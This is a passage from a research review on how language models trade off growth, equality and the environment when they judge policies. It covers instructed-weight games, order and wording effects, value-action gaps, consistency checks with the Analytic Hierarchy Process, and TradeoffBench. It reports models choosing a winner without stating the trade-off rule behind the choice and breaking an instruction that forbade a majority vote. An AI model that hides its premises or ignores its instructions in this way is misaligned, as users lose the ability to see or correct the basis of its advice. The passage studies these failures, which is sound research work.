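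Inequality weights were close to zero in both settings, although GPT-4o mini had penalised a higher Gini coefficient in Chupilkin's experiment. The models tested were different, and a gap between two players is not the same as inequality across a country. A model that gives equal weight to both players' earnings, as these did in the tasks, may also help the poorer player even if it gives no weight to the gap itself.

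A high rating for a green policy may be just as poor a guide to a model's behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), one model ranked a phase-out of coal power by 2030 among its favourite policies, but the paper is about preferences that models do not act on.

### Instructing a model to value the environment

Abels and colleagues then gave each model 24 sets of priorities, described in words without numbers, and checked whether the estimated weights matched. In the purely environmental instruction, for example, they told the model that "your priority is to do what is best for the environment" and that neither player's earnings mattered for their own sake. One of the 24 instructions was to value nothing, so only 23 had intended weights for comparison. The last column below averages the three models' estimates for the purely environmental instruction,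 where the intended weight is 1.

| | Correlation between intended and estimated weights | Estimated environmental weight |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.879 |
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 | 0.985 |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.87 | 0.423 |
| Elicitation tasks | 0.83 | 0.945 |

The correlations are high partly because many of the instructions were extreme. They also don't reveal failures such as the one in the resource dilemma, where models instructed to value only the environment gave it less than half the intended weight. Some choices in that game don't affect the environment, because the stock has already collapsed or will regrow to its maximum anyway. Taking the money in those rounds could have raised the models' estimated material weight, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm that this happened.

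The results from instructed models also cast doubt on the elicitation tasks. Under instructions to give the environment no weight, the average estimate of that weight was 0.029 in the games but 0.209 in the tasks. Under instructions to care only about earnings, the material weight was 0.984 in the games and 0.626 in the tasks. The tasks therefore seem to produce higher environmental weights than the instructions specify, which probably also explains part of the high environmental weight in the uninstructed models. Perhaps models tend to give money to an environmental charity even when instructed to disregard the environment.

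Intermediate priorities were harder to convey. Intended material weights of 1/3 and 1/2 produced almost identical averages in the games, 0.471 and 0.484. The wording may be partly responsible, because one instruction meant to split the weight equally between earnings and the environment said that environmental consequences "receive particularly strong consideration", which a reader could take to mean more than half. The researchers tested only one wording of each instruction. Someone who tells a model in words to put the environment first can expect its choices to move in that direction, but not to match a particular ratio.

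The players' departures from the instructions were at least partly systematic. The full model estimated both the players' weights and their errors. On scenarios left out of the estimation, it predicted choices better than a version that fixed the weights at their intended values and estimated only the errors. It also predicted better than a version that estimated the weights but assumed the players made almost no errors, so both the weights and the errors help to explain the choices.

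### Predicting one game from another

If weights estimated in one game describe something stable about a model, they should help predict its choices in another. Across the instructed models, the environmental and material weights from one game generally matched those from another about as well as the instructions did, and sometimes better. Weights from the elicitation tasks matched less well.

Abels and colleagues also used the weights and error parameters from one game, without adjusting them, to predict actions in another. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player that follows its instructions almost perfectly. Predictions from the reused parameters were usually right at least as often as the ideal player's. They were slightly worse for Qwen when predicting the resource dilemma, and for Muse when predicting the public goods game from the resource dilemma. Parameters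 from the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions for both other games, possibly because it shares features with each.

The carried-over model also assigned much higher probabilities to the language models' choices than the ideal player did. This comparison flatters the carried-over model, because the ideal player treats every action except its top choice as nearly impossible and so scores very badly whenever it is wrong. Predictions of the overall outcomes were mixed, and predictions for the public goods game based on the resource dilemma were always worse than the ideal player's.

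These results make it more credible that the game-based weights describe how the models play. They are weaker evidence of how the models evaluate policy, since all three games used the same kind of tokens, partners and environmental units.

### From players to policy advisers

The environmental weight was lower in the games than in the elicitation tasks, mainly because the weight on money was higher, and nearly all of the weight on money was on the player's own earnings. A model advising a government has no earnings of its own, so it might give the environment as much weight as in the elicitation tasks, or more. Researchers could test this by having a model choose on behalf of two other players.

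A model may, however, adopt the interests of whoever it advises. If a finance ministry asks for advice, the model might treat the ministry's budget as its own earnings and other countries as the partner. Near-zero altruism would then matter a great deal, because a country that cuts its emissions bears the cost while others share the benefit.

Kunkel and colleagues offer some evidence that the user's identity affects models' attitudes to the environment. They tested three models with users claiming one of six professional roles, including a chief financial officer, an economically liberal politician and a campaigner for environmental and social justice. Claiming a role moved the model's position on the two environmental scales, each from 0 to 10, by an average of 0.7 points for GPT-5.2, 1.6 for Grok 4.1 and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers did not test whether these changes in attitude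 affect advice on a particular policy.

Experiments with climate policies mostly do not test how models trade off money against the environment. In *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sets a path for the global carbon price in a climate and energy simulator. The researchers fixed the weights in advance at 0.40 for climate, 0.30 for cost, 0.15 for equity and 0.15 for stable electricity prices. The results therefore measure how well the model searches for a good policy under those weights, not how it would weight the goals itself.

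The benchmark's weights are also misleading at face value because they apply to penalties on different scales. The climate penalty is the square of the temperature rise above 1.5°C, so a five-year period at 2°C lowers the policy's score by 0.40 × 0.5² = 0.10 points. The electricity price penalty is five times the part of a price rise above 5%. A 25% rise over the same period therefore lowers the score by 0.15 × 5 × 0.20 = 0.15 points, more than the half degree of excess warming, even though climate has more than twice the nominal weight. The equity measure compares emissions per head between five world regions and does not record who pays for the policy.

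*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) includes a carbon tax of $200 a ton in a game between industry, government, activists and consumers. The players face the tax as a condition of the scenario, and it makes green products cheaper for consumers, so their choices cannot show how much money they would give up for the environment.

No study appears to have directly tested how models weigh carbon taxes against living costs. Such a test would give numbers for the tonnes of emissions avoided and the increase in household bills, and vary them independently. The models' choices would then imply a price per tonne, which could be compared with the €50 to €200 that Kunkel and colleagues obtained from most models. The test would also have to state what happens to the revenue, because a government that returns it in equal payments can leave many poorer households better off despite their higher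 bills.

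## Whether the weights stay the same when the question changes

A council might estimate a model's weights from one set of policies and then rely on them for the next. This works only if the weights stay the same when irrelevant parts of the question change. Earlier experiments suggest they may not. A model's valuation of ecosystems depended on whether the question mentioned billions or trillions, and models gave the environment more weight in one-off tasks than in games. Some such failures matter more than others, and users can correct for only some of them.

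### Four kinds of consistency

Suppose a user asks a model to choose between a carbon tax and a subsidy for home insulation. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the model may choose the tax in seven runs out of ten and the subsidy in the other three. A user who asks only once can't tell how close the decision was. This inconsistency is the easiest to deal with, because repeating the question and counting the answers shows the model's usual choice.

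Rewording a policy question or reordering its options should not change the model's answer. Repeating the same question doesn't detect this problem, because a model that always picks the first option will give the same answer every time, even though that answer depends entirely on the order the question's writer chose. The user has to ask in both orders and in several wordings.

A model's answers may also imply different weights depending on whether it is asked to score each policy separately, choose between policies, or state whether emissions matter more than household bills. If so, a user who has learned a model's values from a questionnaire can't use them to predict its recommendations. Averaging the weights helps little, because the user would first need to know which way of asking is closest to the real decision.

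A model's comparisons can also contradict one another. If it prefers the tax to the subsidy, the subsidy to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the tax, no fixed scores for the three options could produce its choices. A user who compares two options and then compares the winner with the third would get a result that depends on which pair came first. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, by Zhao, Wang and Peng, includes transitivity, which rules out such cycles, among its criteria for a consistent ranking. Another criterion is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a third policy should not reverse the order of the first two.

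### Order and wording

The order in which options are presented can affect a model's choice a good deal. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, studied this effect in comparisons like those made in hiring and university admissions. They found that position usually had a stronger effect than gender and could lead models to select strictly inferior options. They classified each preference as robust, fragile or indifferent to separate tie-breaking from distorted judgement.

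A model that considers two policies equally good has to pick one, and picking the first does no harm. But a preference for the first option can also override the indicators. With weights of 0.6 on growth and 0.2 each on equality and the environment, the invented policy A scored 0.62 and policy B scored 0.50. If the model adds a bonus of more than 0.12 for being listed first, it will choose B whenever the user mentions B first. Researchers can estimate this bonus like any other weight if they vary the order independently of the outcomes.

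Checking only once whether the order of the options affects a model's answer may not be enough. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests of 30 models that chose between short-term and long-term options. Order mattered much more at some time horizons than at others, and for the Claude models it mattered most at 20 to 50 years. Climate policy often involves such horizons, so a model whose answers about next year's budget don't depend on order could still be affected by it when evaluating a plan for 2050. Changes in wording across eight framings of the scenario also shifted some models' preference for the long-term option by more than 20 percentage points, but barely affected others.

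The weights that Abels and colleagues estimated from games have not been checked this way. The researchers used only one description of each game, so the estimates could depend on the wording.

### General principles and particular choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested whether models apply the principles they endorse. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether employees should be paid according to their contribution, and ten paraphrases of each. They measured a model's stated preference for a principle as the share of paraphrases in which it chose that principle. They then gave the model concrete situations and calculated the share in which its choice followed the principle. The deviation is the absolute difference between the two shares. For example, a model that endorses a principle in 90% of paraphrases and follows it in 70% of situations has a deviation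 of 0.20.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 questions | 0.371 | 0.355 |
| Equality and fairness (5 questions) | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| Reciprocity (4 questions) | 0.617 | 0.288 |

Equality and fairness, the category closest to policy evaluation, had the smallest average deviation for both models. The category had only five questions, so the average is imprecise, and the deviations ranged from 0.10 to 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and from 0 to 0.46 for Gemini. The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

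These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It then had a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five, but refused to have it swerve into two to save the same number. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation, but both choices are consistent with a single weight. An evaluator who counts each death caused by swerving as three deaths from staying on course would swerve into one person, since 3 is less than 5, but not into two, since 6 is more.

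A different answer is harder to justify when only the perspective has changed. In another example, an employee who contributes 5% less than others insists on equal bonuses. GPT-4.1 gave the motive as money when the employee was a colleague, but as the difficulty of measuring performance when the employee was "you". A model with the same tendency might rate a policy more favorably when the user claims to have written it.

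*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) reports a larger test of 56 values, including equality and social power, in 132 scenarios. Each scenario combined one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as inequality or the environment. A model first stated how far it agreed with a value, then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The researchers averaged its answers over eight versions of each prompt. The actions were personal decisions, such as choosing a family's doctor, so the test bears only indirectly on policy.

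The match between statements and actions, measured by F1 score, ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is perfect. These scores understate the agreement because Shen and colleagues coded disagreement with a value as 1 and agreement as 0, and the usual F1 formula ignores cases in which both answers are 0. It therefore leaves out the cases in which a model endorsed a value and acted on it. GPT-4o mini's statement and action conflicted in only 15% of the 7,392 cases. But the 85% match rate overstates its consistency, because a model that endorses most values in both tasks will often match by chance.

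The size of the gap also depends on which answers a model may give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways, first from the model's comparisons of the values in pairs and then from how it resolved 3,000 dilemmas. The correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the value comparisons and the researchers discarded those answers, leaving only the comparisons in which it had a clear preference.

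Many models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the value comparisons. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well reduced the correlation to around zero or below for many models. Too few decisive choices remained to produce a reliable ranking, so the low correlation doesn't mean that the models' choices contradicted their values.

"Depends" is often the best answer to a policy question, because whether growth matters more than equality depends on how much of each is at stake, as the additive model shows. A language model that has to answer without knowing the amounts must guess them, and it may guess differently next time. The low correlations from forced choices therefore reflect both unstable weights and underspecified questions.

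Mahajan and colleagues put the model's own ranking of values into the prompt, but this did not reliably bring its choices into line with the ranking. For the Claude models, it made the match worse. Abels and colleagues cite *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), as evidence that the preferences models express don't always predict their behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman also describe preferences that models do not act on.

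### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Decision analysts can measure how much an evaluator's comparisons contradict each other by using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. For every pair of indicators, the evaluator says how many times as important one is as the other, and the method calculates weights from these answers.

Suppose a model rates growth as twice as important as equality and equality as twice as important as the environment, but rates growth and the environment as equally important. Each entry below is the importance of the row's indicator relative to the column's.

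| | Growth | Equality | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Equality | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Environment | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first two answers imply that growth is four times as important as the environment, which contradicts the third. The weights come from the equation

Aw = λw

where A is the matrix, w is the list of weights and λ is the largest number for which the equation has a solution, known as the largest eigenvalue. The corresponding w is the principal eigenvector, which the analyst rescales to sum to 1. If the answers were perfectly consistent, every entry would equal the ratio of two weights, and λ would equal the number of indicators, n. Contradictions push λ above n.

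Here λ is 3.217, so the consistency index, (λ − n) / (n − 1), is 0.217 / 2 = 0.109. Analysts judge its size by dividing it by the average index of randomly filled matrices, which is about 0.58 for three indicators. The resulting consistency ratio is 0.19, well above the usual limit of 0.1.

The contradiction changes which policy wins. The eigenvector gives weights of 0.41 for growth, 0.33 for equality and 0.26 for the environment. With these weights, policy B beats policy A by 0.544 to 0.539. If the model had rated growth as four times as important as the environment, the weights would have been 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and A would have won by 0.61 to 0.50.

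The ratio shows that the answers conflict, but not which of them is wrong. Either of two revisions would lower the ratio to 0.05, which passes the test. If the model revises the third answer to make growth twice as important as the environment, A wins by 0.58 to 0.52. If it instead revises the first answer to make growth and equality equally important, B wins by 0.56 to 0.50.

A model can get a perfect consistency ratio of zero without any real judgement, by calling every pair of indicators equally important. The comparisons also usually leave out the range of each indicator, so even consistent weights may not apply to the policies under discussion.

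### Tidier weights or better ones

Several systems from 2026 combine this method with language models. In *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model derives criteria from documents, and several copies of the model acting as experts compare them. The system averages the experts' matrices, but the averages often exceed the 0.1 limit. It then looks for the consistent set of weights closest to the averaged answers. The researchers warn that earlier repair methods often focused on getting below the limit and risked distorting what the experts meant.

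A standard version of this repair minimises the squared differences between logarithms. Applied to the three indicators, it makes growth 1.26 times as important as equality, equality 1.26 times as important as the environment, and growth 1.59 times as important as the environment. All three of the model's answers have changed and the consistency ratio is now zero, but the weights are still 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, so they are no more accurate than before.

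*Doc2AHP* adds another model as leader, which can require, for instance, that safety count for significantly more than cost. Any change this makes to the weights reflects the leader's judgement. The paper reports that the full system made more accurate decisions than direct generation on datasets about films, hotels and beer. The system also reads documents and combines several opinions, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from consistency.

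*Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) avoids the problem by having the model score texts, such as product reviews, on each criterion instead of asking it for comparisons. The system then calculates each criterion's importance from how well its scores separate two groups, for example reviews with many helpful votes and reviews with few. The resulting comparisons are consistent by construction, so a low consistency ratio does not show whether the model's own judgements agree.

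Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had four models go through the whole procedure on legal questions with known answers. GPT-4o mini answered 73.3% correctly with ordinary prompting, 78.3% when told to follow the procedure, and 81.7% when the system divided the work among several automatically created agents. The final benchmark has 60 questions, so these gains are about three and five more correct answers. The open models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did notably worse when told to follow the procedure. Qwen 2.5's accuracy changed little in most versions.

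People also struggled with the procedure. Pairs of law students, trained by a specialist, produced 20 sets of criteria and comparisons, and the researchers discarded 12 as invalid or inconsistent. A model that fails the test is therefore not necessarily less coherent than a person.

The gains for GPT-4o mini may have come from listing criteria and considering them one at a time, which can help even if the comparisons conflict. The legal questions also had known answers, while policy weights have no known correct values. A fairer test for policy would have a model compare indicators over stated ranges, calculate weights from those comparisons before and after repairing inconsistencies, and check which set better predicts the model's choices between new policies. If the repaired weights predict no better, the repair has made them consistent without making them a more accurate description of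 how the model chooses.

### Coherent averages, variable answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 18 open and five proprietary models which of two states they preferred, repeating the questions in both orders and recording how often each option won. An algorithm selected the most informative of the roughly 125,000 possible pairs.

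They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², chosen so that the following formula fits the models' choices as closely as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between two utilities, measured in units of the square root, into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

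Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the formula predicted their choices more accurately. The chance that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

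This is compatible with the instability that other studies report. Suppose a model gives three policies average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the square root in the formula is 1 for every pair. It picks the first policy over the second in 69% of runs, the second over the third in 69%, and the first over the third in 84%. The averages form a coherent ranking, but a user who asks once about the first two policies gets the opposite order 31% of the time. If the answers are independent, asking each of the three questions once produces a cycle in 16% of cases.

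Averaging over order can hide even more. A model might choose policy A in 95% of runs when A comes first and in 35% when it comes second. The average is 65%, which looks like a moderate preference for A, but a user who lists B first will usually get B. A model that always chooses the first option averages 50%, so the formula treats it as indifferent.

The variety of the 500 outcomes also makes coherence easier. If the three policies had utilities of 4, 2 and 0, with everything else unchanged, the model would reverse its choice between neighbouring policies in only 2% of runs, and cycles would occur in about 0.05% of cases. Outcomes as different as a parrot and a change in property law may well be that far apart in utility. The policies a minister has to choose between are often much closer, so a low rate of cycles across very different outcomes is little evidence that the model would rank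 those policies consistently.

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated models' utilities for 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and found that most models' political preferences clustered together. The proposals did not include projected effects, so these utilities reflect both the models' weights and their forecasts of what each policy would do.

Their exchange rates come closer to weights. They assume that N units of a good, such as lives saved in a given country, have a utility of

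U = a ln N + b

and estimate a and b for each good. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a rate is hard to interpret on its own. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is the exponential of the difference in b divided by a. A difference of 1 then gives a rate of 2.7 when a is 1, but a rate of 10 when a is 0.43. The extreme rate could mean that GPT-4o strongly favours Japanese lives, or that it has a milder preference and pays little attention to the number of lives. A carbon price estimated this way would have the same weakness if the model hardly responded to the number of tonnes.

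## What models do when no trade-off rule is given

A user who asks a model to compare two policies and "consider the economic, environmental and social effects" has listed the criteria but not said what to do when they conflict. If one policy is better for growth and the other for the climate, either recommendation fits the request. A model that recommends one has added its own trade-off rule, which the user can't see unless the model states it.

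### When the instructions settle the winner

Some comparisons don't need a trade-off rule. One policy dominates another if it is better on at least one indicator and worse on none. The dominant policy has the higher weighted total under any set of positive weights.

In other cases, the winner depends on which weights the user would accept, called the admissible weights. For each admissible set of weights, the second policy's total is subtracted from the first's, and the smallest and largest differences form an interval. If the whole interval is above zero, the first policy wins under every admissible set, and if it is all below zero, the second does. If the interval includes zero, the instructions don't determine a winner.

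Policy A's scores minus policy B's are +0.4 on growth, −0.2 on equality and −0.4 on the environment, so under the additive model

A's lead = 0.4 × growth weight − 0.2 × equality weight − 0.4 × environment weight

| What the user says about the weights | A's lead over B | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.40 to +0.40 | Undetermined |
| Each indicator gets at least 0.2 | −0.20 to +0.12 | Undetermined |
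| Growth gets at least 0.6 | +0.08 to +0.40 | A |
| The environment gets at least as much as growth, and equality at least 0.1 | −0.38 to −0.02 | B |

The last two statements are much less precise than exact weights, but each is enough to settle the choice. In decision analysis, an option is necessarily preferred if it is at least as good as the alternative under every scoring function compatible with what the decision-maker has said, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one (*Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, 2012). When the user says nothing about weights, A and B are both possibly preferred and neither is necessarily preferred.

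A prompt's wording can leave open what the indicators mean as well as how to weight them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model grading text against written criteria has to choose one interpretation of contested terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". "Social effects" is just as open, since it could mean inequality, poverty or trust between neighbours. If a model takes it to mean inequality, it has made that choice for the user before weighing social effects against the other indicators.

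### TradeoffBench

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models identify when their instructions don't determine a winner. The paper uses the term "silent value completion" for a verdict that picks a winner without stating the extra premise it needs. The term describes only the answer, not the model's intentions or internal reasoning.

In TradeoffBench, models compare two short answers to simple questions unrelated to policy, using five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly state that 66 is larger than 11, but one leaves out a required fact and the other exceeds the word limit. The criteria do not specify whether completeness matters more than brevity.

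Pan and colleagues first asked six open models, running without reasoning, which of two answers was better overall. The models could reply only "A", "B" or "tie". On 849 pairs in which each answer beat the other on at least one criterion, they picked a winner 97% to 100% of the time. This condition most resembles an ordinary request for a recommendation, except that the models could not state a premise.

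The main test made it much easier to withhold a verdict. The researchers replaced the answers with a list showing which one had won each criterion, added the label "underdetermined" and explained when to use it. They also told the models not to add weights, priorities or a majority vote. All six models were correct on all 2,566 cases of dominance and all 289 ties. But they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts.

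| | Conflicts in which the model picked a winner | Conflicts with the same winner after a swap of order |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 9% | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10% | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 18% | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22% | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 81% | 176 |

The models kept only about a quarter of these picks when Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers. In 766 conflicts, for example, GLM chose whichever answer came first. All 577 picks that the models kept went to the answer that had won more criteria, even though the instructions had forbidden a majority vote. The models kept none of their picks in the 518 conflicts where each answer had won the same number of criteria.

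The perfect results on dominance also depended on the lists. When the same models had to read the answers instead, with the same rule and labels, they identified the dominant answer in only 45% to 75% of cases.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the rule violations. In a further test, three models judged every possible combination of five comparisons, in both orders and three formats. When the comparisons conflicted, the models picked a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments without reasoning and in only 2 with reasoning. With reasoning, they also judged every case of dominance and equality correctly, so they were not simply withholding all verdicts.

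### GPT-6.1-sol with and without a rule

A model that can follow an explicit trade-off rule may still make its own trade-offs when no rule is given. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 judgments. Under the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. When they left out the rule and asked it to compare each pair on each criterion and then overall, it picked a winner in 176 judgments (44%), even though it could explain itself and could answer "underdetermined".

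GPT-6.1-sol identified a conflict in all 400 judgments in its own comparisons, but in 119 of them (29.8%) it picked a winner without stating a premise. Of these 119 responses, 52 gave no explanation, and some others described the criteria without connecting them to the choice. The model stated a premise in another 52 judgments, usually that the winner had met more criteria. The researchers classed another five judgments as ambiguous.

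GPT-6.1-sol seems to have followed the majority count in many of the silent cases too. It picked a winner in only 6% of judgments where the count was tied, compared with 66% where it was two to one and 96% where it was four to one. When the count was not tied and the model picked a winner, it always picked the answer that was ahead.

The two conditions also differed in their output format, so the missing rule may not explain the whole change from 0% to 44%. Counting criteria can be reasonable. Pan and colleagues accept a majority vote if the model declares it, because the user can then reject it.

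### From short answers to policies

The logical point applies to policies without new evidence, because neither A nor B wins until someone restricts the weights. It is much less certain how often models give policy advice without stating their premises.

Models may conceal their trade-offs less often in policy advice than in TradeoffBench. Policy advice usually comes with some explanation, and GPT-6.1-sol gave better explanations when the material was richer. Pan and colleagues had it judge pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, again without a trade-off rule. It picked a winner in 36 of the 37 judgments where it reported a conflict, and stated a premise for its choice in 29 of those 36. However, the standard for a premise was lenient. A statement that a policy's climate benefits outweigh its slower growth would meet it, but would not tell the user how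 much lost growth would change the model's recommendation.

Models may also rely less on counting when they judge policies. The lists in TradeoffBench didn't name the criteria, so the count was almost the only information the six models had. Policy indicators have familiar meanings, and GPT-4o mini weighted them very unequally in Chupilkin's experiment, which also gave no trade-off rule.

TradeoffBench can't distinguish a majority count from equal weights, because every criterion is pass or fail. Decision researchers call the count tallying, and *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) notes that it ignores the size of each difference. Suppose one policy scores 0.80 on growth, 0.50 on equality and 0.50 on the environment, and another scores 0.40, 0.55 and 0.55. The second policy wins the count two to one, but the first has the higher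 equally weighted average, 0.60 to 0.50.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) provides a test closer to policy. Four small models, each with and without reasoning, chose which of two policies would do more for a community over five years. Each policy had a low, medium or high level of effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation, and neither policy dominated the other. The models had to choose one policy and received no trade-off rule. The table shows how often three simple rules predicted their choices.

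| | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Majority count | 63.8% |
| Equal weights | 68.6% |
| Weights estimated from each model's earlier choices | 83.2% |

The majority count does somewhat better than its score suggests, because ties have to be settled by guessing. If the indicator levels were drawn evenly, about 36% of the pairs would be tied, and the count would be right in roughly 72% of the rest. That is still clearly worse than the estimated weights. When these models received no rule, they mostly applied fairly regular priorities of their own, which users wouldn't know about unless the models disclosed them.

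A model can also miss a conflict before it starts weighing the criteria. Pan and colleagues selected 23 pairs of chatbot responses for which four people agreed that each response was better on some criterion. Even under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgments of these pairs. It followed the rule correctly, but it had judged that one response dominated the other. The same can happen with policy questions that give no figures, because a model that expects no extra growth from A sees no trade-off to disclose.

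### How the list of indicators can decide the verdict

One weakness of a majority count in policy evaluation is that its result depends on how many economic, environmental and social indicators the prompt contains. The three versions below describe the same two policies, A and B. Policy A is better on every economic indicator, and policy B is better on all the others.

| Indicators in the prompt | A is better on | B is better on | Majority |
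|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, equality, environment | 1 | 2 | B |
| GDP growth, employment, household income, equality, environment | 3 | 2 | A |
| GDP growth, employment, household income, Gini coefficient, poverty, emissions, air quality | 3 | 4 | B |

Someone who wanted a particular recommendation could get it by splitting one indicator into several, without misstating any figure. The mix of indicators can also skew a recommendation by accident. A finance ministry's template will probably contain more economic indicators than an environment ministry's, so the same model could give the two ministries opposite recommendations on the same policy.

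Equal weights have the same problem. Suppose A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.4 on each of the three economic indicators in the second version, and their other scores are unchanged. With a weight of 0.2 on each of the five indicators, A wins by 0.62 to 0.50. These totals match those of the evaluator who put 0.6 on growth and 0.2 on each of the others, because the three economic indicators have a combined weight of 0.6.

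Chupilkin's prompts contained five economic indicators, one environmental and one social. If a model scored policies by counting the indicators on which each did better, a policy that did slightly better on all five economic indicators would beat one that did much better on inequality and pollution. GPT-4o mini did not score policies this way, but a model that did would appear strongly pro-growth with this list and pro-environment with a list of mostly environmental indicators.

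Overlapping criteria cause similar problems when models grade text. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses, one that explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours and one that mainly makes a recommendation. The second is less informative but scores higher, because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. The paper proposes a version of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which can reduce the weight of minor criteria but does not necessarily prevent double counting. If a model judges each of three economic indicators to be as important as the environment, the three together will get three times the environment's weight.

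Assigning weights to groups of indicators avoids the problem. If the economic group has a weight of 0.4, it keeps that weight whether the prompt has one economic indicator or five. A user who doesn't want to set weights can at least merge related indicators, ask again and see whether the recommendation changes. TradeoffBench always uses five criteria, so it doesn't show how often merging would change the recommendation.

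### Declaring the premise

Pan and colleagues propose first checking whether the instructions determine a winner. Ordinary software can do this once it has the scores. If the instructions don't determine one, the model or the user can add an assumption, but should state it. For A and B, a model could report that A wins if the weight on growth exceeds the weight on the environment plus half the weight on equality. It could then recommend A on the stated assumption that growth has a weight of at least 0.6.

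A user who doesn't add a premise must accept that some cases will stay undecided. The researchers measured this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. They applied three rules to people's own ratings in 30,425 comparisons. The last column below covers only the cases that each rule decided and the rule above it did not, excluding those where the person declared an overall tie. The final figure in that column is calculated from the published counts.

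| Rule | Share of all cases decided | Newly decided cases that contradict the person's overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance only | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Any weights between 0.2 and 0.4 | 80.5% | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 87.8% | 13.1% |

Each stronger assumption makes it possible to decide more cases, but the added decisions are wrong more often. Equal weights still matched the person's choice in 87% of cases in the hardest group, so a user who wanted a quick answer might accept that risk.

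Declared weights can also prevent a majority of criteria from overriding a single important one. In another version, Pan and colleagues allowed the weight on the criterion of trust, ethics and safety to reach 0.55, while the other three could reach only 0.40. A chatbot that won three of the four criteria was the overall winner if it lost on, for example, communication style, but the result was undetermined if it lost on trust, ethics and safety. A government could treat emissions in the same way.

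Withholding a verdict unless one option dominates would be a much bigger problem for policies than for chatbot answers. People who like a chatbot's answer probably tend to rate it well on everything, so one answer often dominates, whereas policies that reach a minister usually involve a real conflict. If two policies differ on all seven of Chupilkin's outcomes, and each outcome is independently equally likely to favour either one, one policy would dominate in only 2 of 128 cases. A model that withheld a verdict in the other 126 would be of little use as an adviser.

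Trying to reduce this drawback by learning the weights from a few of the user's own choices worked poorly. In another dataset, the researchers used up to four earlier choices by each of 80 people to narrow the admissible weights. This decided only 110 more of 4,847 cases. Again excluding ties, 15% of the new verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice.

Getting the scores right mattered more than the trade-off rule. In the same data, Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 cases that dominance could decide. Verdicts calculated from a person's own ratings contradicted that person's overall choice 0.6% of the time. This rose to 28.8% when the researchers applied the same rule to the average ratings of three other people. A policy verdict can therefore follow from its declared premises and still be wrong for the user, if the model scores equality or community life differently than the user would.

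Users who ask which policy is better want an answer. They may be deliberately leaving the trade-off to the model, and "underdetermined" doesn't help a council that has to vote tonight. This is a good reason for a model to give a verdict in most cases, but not to hide the weights behind it. The model can state them in one sentence alongside its recommendation, which readers can skip or challenge.

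If the model also applies a minimum standard, the sentence has to state that standard as well as the weights, because an environmental minimum could rule out A however much weight growth gets.

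## Whether the stated reason is the one that drove the choice

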